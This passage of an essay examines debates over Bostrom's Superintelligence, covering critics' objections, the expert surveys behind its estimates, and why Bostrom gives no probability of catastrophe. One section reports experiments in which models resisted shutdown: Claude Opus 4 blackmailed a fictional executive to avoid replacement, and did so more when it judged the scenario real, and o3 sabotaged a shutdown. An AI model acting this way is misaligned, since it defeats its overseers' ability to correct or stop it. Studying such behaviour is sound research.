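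Ng had a more serious argument that drew less attention. Translation programs had already read nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people. Gates was arguing at about this time that a machine could become superhuman by reading the internet. Ng's example showed that reading was not enough with the algorithms of 2015, and he said human-level AI would need very different ones. He guessed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he didn't know.

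Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied to Musk and Hawking in December 2014. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reprints passages in which he objects that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared worrying that AI will pursue its own purposes to worrying that a calculator will start making its own calculations. He traced the confusion to people's fear of becoming irrelevant. He made the same diagnosis with the phrase "Frankenstein complex", which fits a creature that turns on its maker better than one that follows a badly written instruction. Etzioni still opened a 2017 lecture with Musk's demon and with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's advice that people afraid of the Terminator should close their door.

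Etzioni was right that calculators, and most AI in 2014, had no autonomy. But Muehlhauser expected people to build machines that make and carry out plans, because such machines are useful. He had never suggested that machines would develop ambitions on their own. Companies have since built them, and sell AI agents that work on long tasks without supervision, which is the kind of autonomy Etzioni thought critics were imagining.

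The psychologist Steven Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asked why a clever robot would want to depose its masters, and remarked that being smart is not the same as wanting something. *Superintelligence 12*, from Katja Grace's reading group, reproduces the passage beside its summary of Bostrom. Pinker seems not to have realised that his remark agrees with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence does not bring any particular desire with it. They disagree about whether a machine might still seek power. Bostrom thinks it could do so as a means to almost any goal, with no love of domination. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made a similar reply to Michael Shermer, pointing out that an AI would not need emotions or consciousness to be a threat.

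By 2016 Etzioni was criticising Bostrom by name. He surveyed AI researchers, found that most thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and treated this as evidence against the danger. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. He and Dafoe compared the complaint that pessimists ignore AI's benefits to telling nuclear engineers not to discuss meltdowns because electricity is cheap. Etzioni apologised for quoting a colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still disagreed about many of the details, but accepted that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

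Chiang objected that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", according to Salon (2017), because a machine that wrecks the world to maximise one quantity behaves like a company chasing growth. This may well explain why executives found the strawberry example so easy to believe, but it doesn't make them wrong. If companies can do great damage without hating anyone, that is some evidence that a more capable maximiser could too.

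Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this as a formal argument and finds it unconvincing. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in one year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than warnings about extinction. More money for AI could also pay for work on both kinds of problem. Even if talk of extinction does distract people, the risk could still be real. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not from a neutral source, though its reasoning is easy to check.

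### Objections to Bostrom's own premises

Two critics who had read the book attacked its own arguments. Goertzel, the AI researcher who thought Yudkowsky had already expressed all its big ideas, accepted that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people, perhaps soon. He objected to the words "in principle" in Bostrom's statement of orthogonality. He pointed out that the laws of physics also allow, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. He thought Bostrom should ask which goals real machines are likely to have, given that engineers will build, teach and live with them rather than pick a mind at random from all possible minds.

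This is a good objection to orthogonality taken alone. Bostrom's reply is that hurried engineers will choose a goal that is easy to program. Goertzel thinks that applies only to machines built to maximise a reward. A system that picked up human values by dealing with people might learn the wrong lessons, but nobody would have to write a formula for happiness. A member of the reading group made a similar point in 2014. He suggested asking the machine for ten paperclips and then nothing, "without killing people". If it couldn't understand that condition, he asked, why suppose that it understood the rest of the request?

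AI's development has favoured Goertzel's view here. Today's leading systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and take instructions in ordinary language, so they usually grasp the unstated limits of a request. But Bostrom accepted that a machine would understand people and doubted that it would care. A system can describe human values very well without being guided by them.

Goertzel was equally unimpressed by instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim that a "broad spectrum" of agents would share certain subgoals. He asked whether "broad" meant 90 per cent of agents or 0.01 per cent, and compared the thesis to a dog predicting that superintelligent dogs will live for sex, meat and running around in fields. He also described a competition between two powerful AIs, one that insists its successors share its identity and goals and one that builds the strongest successor it can. He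 argued that the second should win because it has more designs to choose from, so AIs that insist on preserving their identity and goals would die out.

If that is right, self-preservation is less universal than Omohundro thought. This is not obviously good news, because a contest with no fixed purpose, won by whichever machine builds the most powerful successor, gives people little reason to expect kind treatment. Goertzel answers that nobody knows, and that Bostrom has shown only that disaster is possible.

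In *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk at a web developers' conference in Zagreb, Maciej Ceglowski (2016) challenged the premises of the AI risk argument one by one, mostly with jokes. He argued that intelligence does not guarantee control, because Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, and the Australian army lost to the emus in the 1930s despite using machine guns. He also doubted that intelligence guarantees ambition, since the smartest person he had ever met was a flatmate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. He thought a real paperclip maximiser would spend its time writing poems about paperclips, because complex minds have complex motives.

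Ceglowski's examples of the cat and the emus challenge the claim that a clever machine would get its way, but they are not very persuasive. People lose particular contests with animals, yet they still decide how many cats and emus there are. His example of the poems directly challenges orthogonality. Here he was generalising from humans, whose motives are complicated because of evolution. A chess program can become much stronger without developing any new goals. But chess programs are narrow, and in 2016 nobody had a general machine on which to test the claim.

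His best points are about takeoff. He said AI was succeeding because engineers trained fairly simple neural networks on vast amounts of data. Such a network has no separate part for intelligence that the machine could keep improving, just as a surgeon can't find and enlarge the part of the brain that is good at surgery. Improving the network meant training it again on more data. He added that the best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because their ability depends on everyone else's. Both points suggest that self-improvement would be slow and would need a lot of outside help. But they don't show that it would stop, because a capable machine with access to data, computers and money could also do the retraining.

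The philosopher David Thorstad gave a more careful version of this case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that good ideas usually get harder to find and that overall progress is limited by its slowest part. For example, chip makers needed many times more researchers in recent decades than in the early 1970s to maintain the same rate of doubling. This counts against Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance, which depends on effort having stayed roughly constant. People who expect a fast takeoff can answer that machines would supply the extra researchers, in the millions if needed. The disagreement is then about whether a million fast researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments and factories.

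One of Ceglowski's arguments supports Bostrom's case. Ceglowski said that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no chance of writing a perfect moral code for a machine that rewrites itself thousands of times. Bostrom would agree, and call that the reason to worry. Ceglowski's other complaints were about the believers, and while they may be fair comment on Silicon Valley, they don't refute Bostrom's argument. He compared the believers to a cult with an unanswerable case for the arrival of a UFO. He also thought that some executives were acting out Bostrom's list of skills an AI would need to take over the world. His favourite example was Altman, who was planning new cities and working behind the scenes on an election.

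Academic philosophers wrote less against the book than its fame would suggest. Agar (2016), in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, thought it rational to act on the assumption that people would solve the control problem, and wrong to delay AI's benefits for fear of something very improbable. But he and Bostrom disagree about whether it is improbable. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any rigorous scholarly work on the skeptical side. One exception they name is a 2022 paper by Michael Cannon and Vincent Müller, the philosopher who had run the survey of AI experts with Bostrom.

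Müller and Cannon argue that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in two different senses that his argument needs. To outwit all of humanity, a machine must have general intelligence, the kind that lets people think about anything, including whether their goals are worth having. To keep a foolish goal forever, it must be intelligent only about the means to that goal. If they are right, no single machine fits both halves of the argument. Bostrom's defenders can reply that a machine could think about its goal without giving it up. It could read all of moral philosophy, understand it, and judge each conclusion by how many paperclips it would produce. The technology leaders never mentioned the question of whether such a mind is possible.

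Some critics still misread the orthogonality thesis. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* takes "orthogonal" to mean that an AI's goals may conflict with human ones. Bostrom means that you can infer almost nothing about a machine's goals from how intelligent it is. The article mainly objects that his premises are anthropomorphic, since programmers put goals into software and nothing in the code corresponds to desire. It then grants that a machine without feelings could in theory wipe people out while pursuing its task, which is all that Bostrom claims.

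### Tests of instrumental goals

In 2015 Goertzel suggested studying treacherous turns through experiments on AI systems less intelligent than people. Ten years later researchers were doing so. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave sixteen models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In one scenario a model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down and replace it. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of trials, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

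The same year, Palisade Research, a non-profit group, set models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it, and far more often without that instruction. This resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being unplugged, but the models may have been confused about which instruction took priority. When researchers at Google DeepMind later rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the models stopped resisting.

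Anthropic had also left its models few options apart from blackmail or accepting replacement, and the human writing that such systems learn from includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down. So the experiments show that current AI can act to avoid shutdown without anyone asking it to, but not whether it does so by reasoning about means and ends, as Bostrom supposed, or by imitating those stories. An agent with a real email account would do the same damage in either case.

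The evidence on the treacherous turn is mixed. These models misbehaved while they were still weak enough for people to catch them, giving the early warning Bostrom feared nobody would get. But Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the trials where it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 per cent where it stated that it was being tested.

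## How far does the book avoid numbers, and was that deliberate?

*Superintelligence* contains plenty of numbers. Bostrom calculates that another jump in growth as large as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions would make the world economy double about every two weeks. He also estimates that rerunning the evolution of intelligence by brute force within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3 × 10^16. An engineer could make the process much less wasteful than evolution was, but Bostrom can't tell whether that would reduce the computation by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. He admits he can learn almost nothing from this estimate about when human-level AI will arrive.

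Bostrom is willing to use numbers, and even includes a calculation that failed. But he never gives his own probability that superintelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, and includes only other people's estimates of it.

### Whom the surveys asked

Those estimates come from a questionnaire that Bostrom and Vincent Müller sent out in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines its milestone, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom chose "high-level" because they had found that "human-level" put people off. In his book, Bostrom kept the definition and the initials but changed "high-level" back to "human-level".

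They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers for the whole sample were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They also asked, assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, how likely superintelligence was within two years and within thirty years of it, and how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run. For the second of these, respondents divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

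Müller and Bostrom approached four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. The second had come to Oxford in December 2012 for two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Müller and Bostrom organised one of these and hosted the other. The other two groups were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field.

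| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 and 30 years of HLMI | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% and 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% and 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% and 55% | 6% |
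| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% and 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% and 75% | 18% |

Some accounts, including Khatchadourian's, give 2050 as the survey's median date for an even chance of human-level AI. That is correct for the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, but the median for the whole sample was 2040. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies and pulled the combined median towards its own. An earlier, smaller survey that Bostrom ran with his colleague Anders Sandberg in 2011 also had a median of 2050, so the two are easy to confuse.

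The median doesn't show how late some of the answers were. The mean year for an even chance of HLMI was 2081, because a few people chose dates centuries away, and the form accepted any year up to 5000. When asked when the chance would reach 90 per cent, 28 people ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those replies out of their averages. Counting them as later than any date would probably make the 2075 median later.

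The answers about catastrophe depend even more on who replied. The average probability, weighted by number of replies, was about 22 per cent in the two conference groups and about 7 per cent in the other two. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between theoretical and technical people, but they also report that the vast majority of the AGI group do technical work. A simpler explanation is that people who travel to a conference on general AI already expect it to be powerful.

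People who thought the whole subject foolish may also have ignored the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, refused to take part and called it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom's letter to the most-cited authors said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, including the word "Dangers", which is unlikely to have reassured anyone who shared Dreyfus's view. To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to answer, and three did. Two of the three were from the most-cited group, and both expected HLMI earlier than that group's median, so Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected it later. They acknowledge that three replies are far too few to settle the question, and people who answer after a reminder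 may differ from those who never answer.

Bostrom writes that other surveys gave similar results. But he and Müller also reproduce a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 100 of 123 people thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a higher standard than performing most professions, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Still, anyone who saw only the Dartmouth poll would have formed a very different idea of what experts believed.

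### Did the surveys make guesswork look scientific?

Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, conclude in *Making AI Inevitable* that Bostrom's use of expert surveys hid the influence of Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil and gave the predictions "an air of scientific credibility". Vinge and Kurzweil had inferred a coming singularity from the accelerating pace of technology. Bostrom rejects their arguments and turns to the surveys instead. But many AI researchers had absorbed Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas by then, and the respondents perhaps more than most. If so, Bostrom was relying on the same ideas in the form of expert opinion. Fisher and Severini also cite the low response rate, and calculate that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people asking the questions.

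This criticism weakens the figure for catastrophe more than the dates. Without the two conference groups, the median year for an even chance of HLMI moves only from 2040 to 2050, but the average chance of catastrophe falls from 18 per cent to about 7. Fisher and Severini have no direct evidence of what the respondents had read or believed, and infer it from how common such ideas were in the field.

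They also make Bostrom sound surer than he was. In their summary, he concludes that human-level AI is "likely" by the middle of the century, if not considerably sooner. He actually wrote that it has a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by then, and a "non-trivial chance" of arriving considerably sooner or much later. They left out the possibility of a much later arrival, which is the part a skeptic would care about.

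Fisher and Severini accept that expert surveys are respectable social science, and it is hard to see what Bostrom could have used instead. Luke Muehlhauser discussed the alternatives in his December 2014 article for the World Economic Forum. He conceded that AI scientists are experts at building systems, not at long-range forecasting, and that their record of predicting progress was mixed at best. A review of more than a thousand technology forecasts had found that models and trend lines usually beat expert opinion. But trend lines work for computer hardware, which had improved fairly steadily, and not for breakthroughs in algorithms, whose timing nobody can predict. He therefore advised people to distrust anyone who was confident that HLMI was either close or far away.

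Muehlhauser also chose his figures carefully. He quoted only the most-cited authors' estimates, which averaged 8 per cent for existential catastrophe, rather than the more alarming combined figure of 18 per cent. He pointed out that they gave the most weight, 40 per cent, to an "on balance good" outcome.

The surveys show that some leading researchers took the possibility of disaster seriously. If the most-cited people in a field put the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent on average, their colleagues can't easily dismiss it as a fantasy of outsiders. But the surveys can't establish whether the true chance is 8 per cent, 18 per cent or one in a thousand. Bostrom warns that the samples are small and the opinions themselves unreliable, says that the surveys allow no strong conclusion, and claims only that the topic is "worth a closer look". Brundage thought this part of the book notably clear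 and level-headed, and recommended it as an introduction for readers new to AI.

### The missing number

Bostrom's own views differ from the experts' on all three questions. They gave only a 10 per cent chance that HLMI would not exist by 2075, which he thinks is too low even for 2100. He gives a higher probability than they did to superintelligence following soon after HLMI. He also has a "more polarized outlook" on the consequences, and thinks an extremely good or extremely bad outcome is somewhat more likely than anything in between.

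That last remark is the closest he comes to a probability of catastrophe. The whole sample gave 24 per cent to an extremely good outcome and 18 per cent to an existential catastrophe, a total of 42 per cent for the two extremes. Bostrom's remark implies a total above 50 per cent, but he does not say how he would divide it. Someone who gives an extremely good outcome 50 per cent and a catastrophe 5 per cent could agree with the remark, and so could someone who reverses the two figures.

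The obvious place for a number is Bostrom's eighth chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?", but he answers in words. He calls catastrophe a "plausible" default outcome. He writes that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike any human's and "would likely" have reasons to gather resources without limit. He admits that the reasoning has loose ends, and concludes that people should view such scenarios with "grave concern". The chapter's only percentage, 95, is how sure an imaginary AI has to be that a plan will produce a million paperclips before it stops looking for a better one.

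In the preface, Bostrom lists the qualifiers he uses throughout the book, from "possibly" and "might" to "very likely" and "almost certainly". He calls them an "unsightly smudge" but says he placed each one carefully and deliberately. A reader should therefore take "likely" in the eighth chapter to mean more than "may", although Bostrom gives no scale for converting either word into a percentage.

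Bostrom then says that the qualifiers are not enough. He writes that many of the book's points are "probably wrong", and that he has probably missed considerations important enough to overturn some or all of his conclusions. Khatchadourian found that the endnote to this admission reads "I don't know which ones." Bostrom insists that his modesty is genuine, but also that the other published views are substantially worse, including the usual one that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now.

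He also turns the experts' percentages into words. A 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2040 becomes a "fairly sizeable" chance by the middle of the century. In the same summary, he writes that a wide range of outcomes, including some as bad as human extinction, "may have a significant chance of occurring". He hedges twice here, with "may" and "chance". The experts' dates are in a table, where they are easy to copy, but their answers about catastrophe are in a bar chart, and the paragraph that introduces it contains no figures.

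### Estimates from 2002 and 2008

Bostrom had published a number for existential risk twelve years before *Superintelligence*. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), he wrote that it would be "misguided" to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion.

The figure covers every kind of existential disaster, from nuclear war and engineered viruses to a world government that permanently stops progress. He set no deadline for it. He did not say how much of the risk came from AI, but as a basis for discussion he ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly in order of likelihood. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches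 off. His estimate for AI could have been almost any part of the 25 per cent, so it would be wrong to quote the whole figure as the risk from AI.

Bostrom thought at the time that such numbers were meaningful, and he argued in the same paper that decisions about risk have to rest on the best subjective estimate available. His example was the first atomic test, which some physicists had worried would ignite the atmosphere. This later turned out to be impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk because nobody could be sure beforehand. He even described a way to find the total risk, which was to list the possible disasters, give each a probability and add them up, but he published the list without the probabilities.

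Bostrom later became more wary of his own figure. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) repeated it as the risk "in this century", a limit missing from the original sentence. He suggested that publication bias might explain alarming estimates like this one, because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. He still found it unsettling that the people who had studied the question seemed to agree that the danger was serious.

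In July 2008 Bostrom's own institute, FHI, polled the people at its Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median estimates were a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity before 2100 and a 19 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by then. The respondents had chosen to spend several days discussing catastrophes, and Bostrom did not say whether he shared their views.

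That 5 per cent is not directly comparable with the 18 per cent from the later survey. The 2008 question was about extinction by a certain date, whether or not anyone had built the machines. In 2012 and 2013 respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, had no deadline, and could count disasters that leave survivors. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within the century if it arrives, would answer 5 per cent to the first question and at least 10 per cent to the second.

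### Caution or strategy?

Bostrom must have left out his own probability deliberately. He helped write a questionnaire that asked more than 500 people to put a percentage on existential catastrophe. He then published their answers and said how he disagreed with them, but did not fill in the questionnaire himself. He does not seem to have explained the omission.

Bostrom could have left the number out because he did not think he knew it, or because he worried about how people would react. The preface supports the first explanation, where he says that his qualifiers show how uncertain he is. So does his 2009 remark about publication bias, which applies to any figure he might have put in a book about AI. His disagreements with the experts support it too. He thinks human-level machine intelligence will probably take longer than they expect, which makes the danger less urgent, and that superintelligence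 will follow sooner, which makes it worse. Someone choosing what to reveal in order to frighten people would have left out the first view.

A single probability of catastrophe would also be hard to interpret. Bostrom's argument is about what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent catastrophe, and he wrote the book partly to encourage that effort. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent without enough work on controlling AI and 10 per cent with it. Someone who thinks the work has an even chance of getting done should put the overall chance at 45 per cent, but that figure depends largely on a guess about how people will behave, including how they will respond to the book.

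The evidence for a communication strategy is more indirect. When Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the subject had belonged to "cranks", he gave the example of a retired physicist who can no longer do serious work and so writes a popular book and pontificates. A philosopher who did not want to be seen as a crank had a good reason not to publish a precise probability of human survival. Khatchadourian suspected similar caution. He describes Bostrom as preferring to be "a cartographer rather than a polemicist", but senses an underlying argument and "perhaps a fear of being forthright about it". Bostrom did not confirm this impression, and his remark about cranks was about why academics had avoided the subject, not about probabilities.

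Bostrom adjusted his message to his listeners once the book was out. In 2015 Khatchadourian watched him address AI researchers at the Royal Society in London, where he avoided talking about existential risk and began by assuring them that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. In *Letter from Utopia*, a later interview, Bostrom worried that AI developers might feel vilified and respond by closing ranks and denying that there was any danger. He wanted them on the same side as the people working on safety. But both examples date from after the book had made him famous, and in *Letter from Utopia* he also said that he had no particular audience in mind when he wrote the book.

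In the same interview he said that he was trying to discuss the future more precisely, and complained that people now use "exponential" to mean "fast". Writing "significant chance" where he could have given a number seems to conflict with that aim, unless he thought a precise figure would overstate what he knew.

At the Royal Society, Bostrom also complained that people tended to think controlling AI was either probably hopeless or easy. Either view could lead people to conclude that they need not do anything. A high number from him might have encouraged the first view and a low one the second. He never gave this as his reason for leaving the number out, but it is the most plausible strategic motive.

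Caution is still the better-supported explanation, though concern for his reputation probably reinforced it. Publishing a number he couldn't defend would have been careless and could have made Bostrom look like a crank, so both motives favoured leaving it out. He may also have thought his argument didn't need a number. In 2002 he had written that even a probability of about 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention, because so much was at stake. If he still believed that in 2014, he only had to persuade readers that the danger was not negligible, and a figure of his own would have given critics an easier target than the argument.

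## Did the absence of a probability help the book to spread?

Bostrom probably left out his own probability of catastrophe because he did not trust any figure he could give. The omission might still have helped the book spread. Critics had no number to attack. Readers only had to accept that catastrophe was a real possibility and that an enormous amount was at stake, and they could supply their own odds and dates. The cautious tone may also have made the book safe for a famous person to recommend.

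Nobody seems to have tested this idea directly, for instance by giving half the readers in a group the original book and the other half a copy in which Bostrom puts the chance at 15 per cent. The evidence is indirect and comes from how critics and endorsers behaved, from experiments on how people respond to uncertain statements about floods or unemployment, and from how other books on the same subject fared.

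### What critics attacked

Precise forecasts do attract criticism. In 2022 Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that artificial general intelligence would most likely arrive by 2029. Within days Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, accused him of misleading the public. Two years later Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and Fortune (2024) noted that his forecasts are often premature. Gates had already joked in Australia about Kurzweil's date of 2029.

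All of these were dates, though, and a probability of catastrophe is much harder to disprove. If Bostrom had written "15 per cent" and the world had survived, he could have said that he expected it to. If it had not survived, nobody would have been left to check the estimate. A critic could still have asked where the figure came from, and Bostrom would have had no good answer.

Leaving out the figure spared him that question but not much else. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists more than thirty objections that people have raised to the idea that AI is dangerous. They include the claims that superintelligence is impossible, that people can always switch a machine off, that an AI without a body can't hurt anyone, and that the people who worry can't write code. Hardly any of them depend on how likely the worried person thinks disaster is. (Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks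 the skeptics are mistaken, but his list is still a fair guide to what they say.)

Critics also attacked the numbers that *Superintelligence* does contain. Etzioni ran his own survey of researchers, and Fisher and Severini criticized Bostrom's response rates. If Bostrom had given a probability, it might therefore have drawn some attention away from his premises. That would have been bad for the debate, but less clearly bad for the book, since controversy also attracts readers.

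### Small odds and very high stakes

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent can agree that the subject deserves serious research, and can recommend the same book about it. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the chance of extinction), which is about the death toll of the Second World War. A 20 per cent chance amounts to 1.6 billion.

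They may disagree about measures with greater drawbacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ten-year pause in AI development would halve the risk but cause 200 million deaths by delaying new medicines. For someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, the pause saves 40 million expected lives and loses five times as many. For someone who puts it at 20 per cent, the pause saves 800 million and is well worthwhile. The gain and the loss are equal when the risk is 5 per cent.

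Safety research is different because it costs so little that almost anyone would pay for it, even if it removed only a hundredth of the risk. That reduction would save an expected 800,000 lives at the lower estimate and 16 million at the higher one.

Because Bostrom tends to count future people, the missing probability seems less important than it is. If 8 trillion lives are at stake, halving even a 1 per cent risk saves an expected 40 billion, and the pause is easily justified. But most readers probably care more about people alive now, and for them the difference between a 1 and a 20 per cent risk could decide whether they support the pause.

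In 2014 and 2015 the question of probability hardly came up. A technology leader who took the book seriously could fund research, sign a letter or call for some regulation, and all of these make sense even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Altman reasoned roughly this way when he compared AI with an engineered virus.

This argument can also be made with a number, however. Bostrom made it in 2002, in the same paper where he put the total existential risk at 25 per cent or more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, make it with a figure of 10 per cent in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than that. The figure lets them make this comparison, which they use to argue for a measure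 as demanding as a worldwide ban on training AI systems above a certain size.

### Musk supplies a date

In November 2014 Musk commented on Jaron Lanier's essay "The Myth of AI" on the website Edge.org. He said that progress in AI was close to exponential, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was. He wrote that "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," or "10 years at most."

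The comment soon disappeared from the site. Musk had meant it to be private, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*. But the text is well documented. Business Insider's *Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years* printed it, and a reader had copied it within a day or so into a forum thread, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* cites confirmation from his spokespeople. SlashGear's copy has "artificial general intelligence" where the others have "artificial intelligence", and includes a remark that Musk is normally in favour of technology. The sentence about five years is the same in all the copies, and none of them mentions the killer robots in Business Insider's headline.

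Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* three months earlier, but he can't have taken this timing from it, because Bostrom thinks a breakthrough is only "somewhat likely" this century. Gates spoke of a few decades, and Altman was unsure whether it would take ten years or a hundred. All three men praised the book, and they could do so because most of Bostrom's argument is compatible with almost any date.

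This is the best evidence that leaving questions open helped the book to spread, but the book mainly left open the date. Bostrom did discuss timing, and he printed the experts' estimates in a table. Musk ignored them in favour of what he had heard about DeepMind, and he might have ignored a probability just as easily.

His ten-year period ended in late 2024. It is hard to say whether the forecast failed, because "something seriously dangerous" could describe many events.

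### What people hear in "very unlikely"

Psychologists have studied how readers interpret words used in place of percentages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses a fixed scale in which "very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" means a probability below 10 per cent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read thirteen sentences from the panel's 2007 report and move a slider to the probability they thought the scientists had in mind.

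Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the panel's guide to its terms, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each term. The table gives the median answers and combines the first two groups because neither had numbers in the text.

| Term | The panel's meaning | Median reading, words alone | Median reading, words with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
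| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The volunteers read the extreme terms as less extreme than intended, and those given only words did not distinguish, on average, between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". They also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Letting them look up the guide helped only slightly.

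The wording of the test sentences may explain part of this. Budescu and his colleagues reworded four of them to get enough examples of the negative terms, and three of those four contain a double negative, such as "unlikely that there has not been" warming. But the pattern also appeared in later work. In a study covering 24 countries, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that members of the public put "very unlikely" at 41 per cent on average.

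These experiments did not test the phrases that matter most in *Superintelligence*, such as "plausible default outcome" and "could easily". Bostrom gives no scale for them, so his readers' interpretations probably vary at least as much as the volunteers' did. One reader may take "plausible" to mean 5 per cent and another 60, and both may finish the chapter believing they agree with him and with each other. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication". It is a fault in a scientific report, but it could help a book win a wide circle of admirers.

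### Do words protect the author?

The evidence mostly suggests that a writer is more likely to look foolish using words than giving a numerical probability, but words can seem safer, which might be another reason to prefer them.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments online with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some people read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure was uncertain and could be "somewhat higher or lower". The average rating of trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The results were much the same for tigers in India and for global warming.

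Over all four experiments, the verbal warning lowered trust in the figure by about half a standard deviation, while the numerical range lowered it by less than a sixth of a standard deviation. The warning also slightly lowered trust in the people behind the figure, which the range hardly affected. The team then ran a test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website by changing one sentence in a live article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made readers see the rate as less certain but did not reduce their trust in it.

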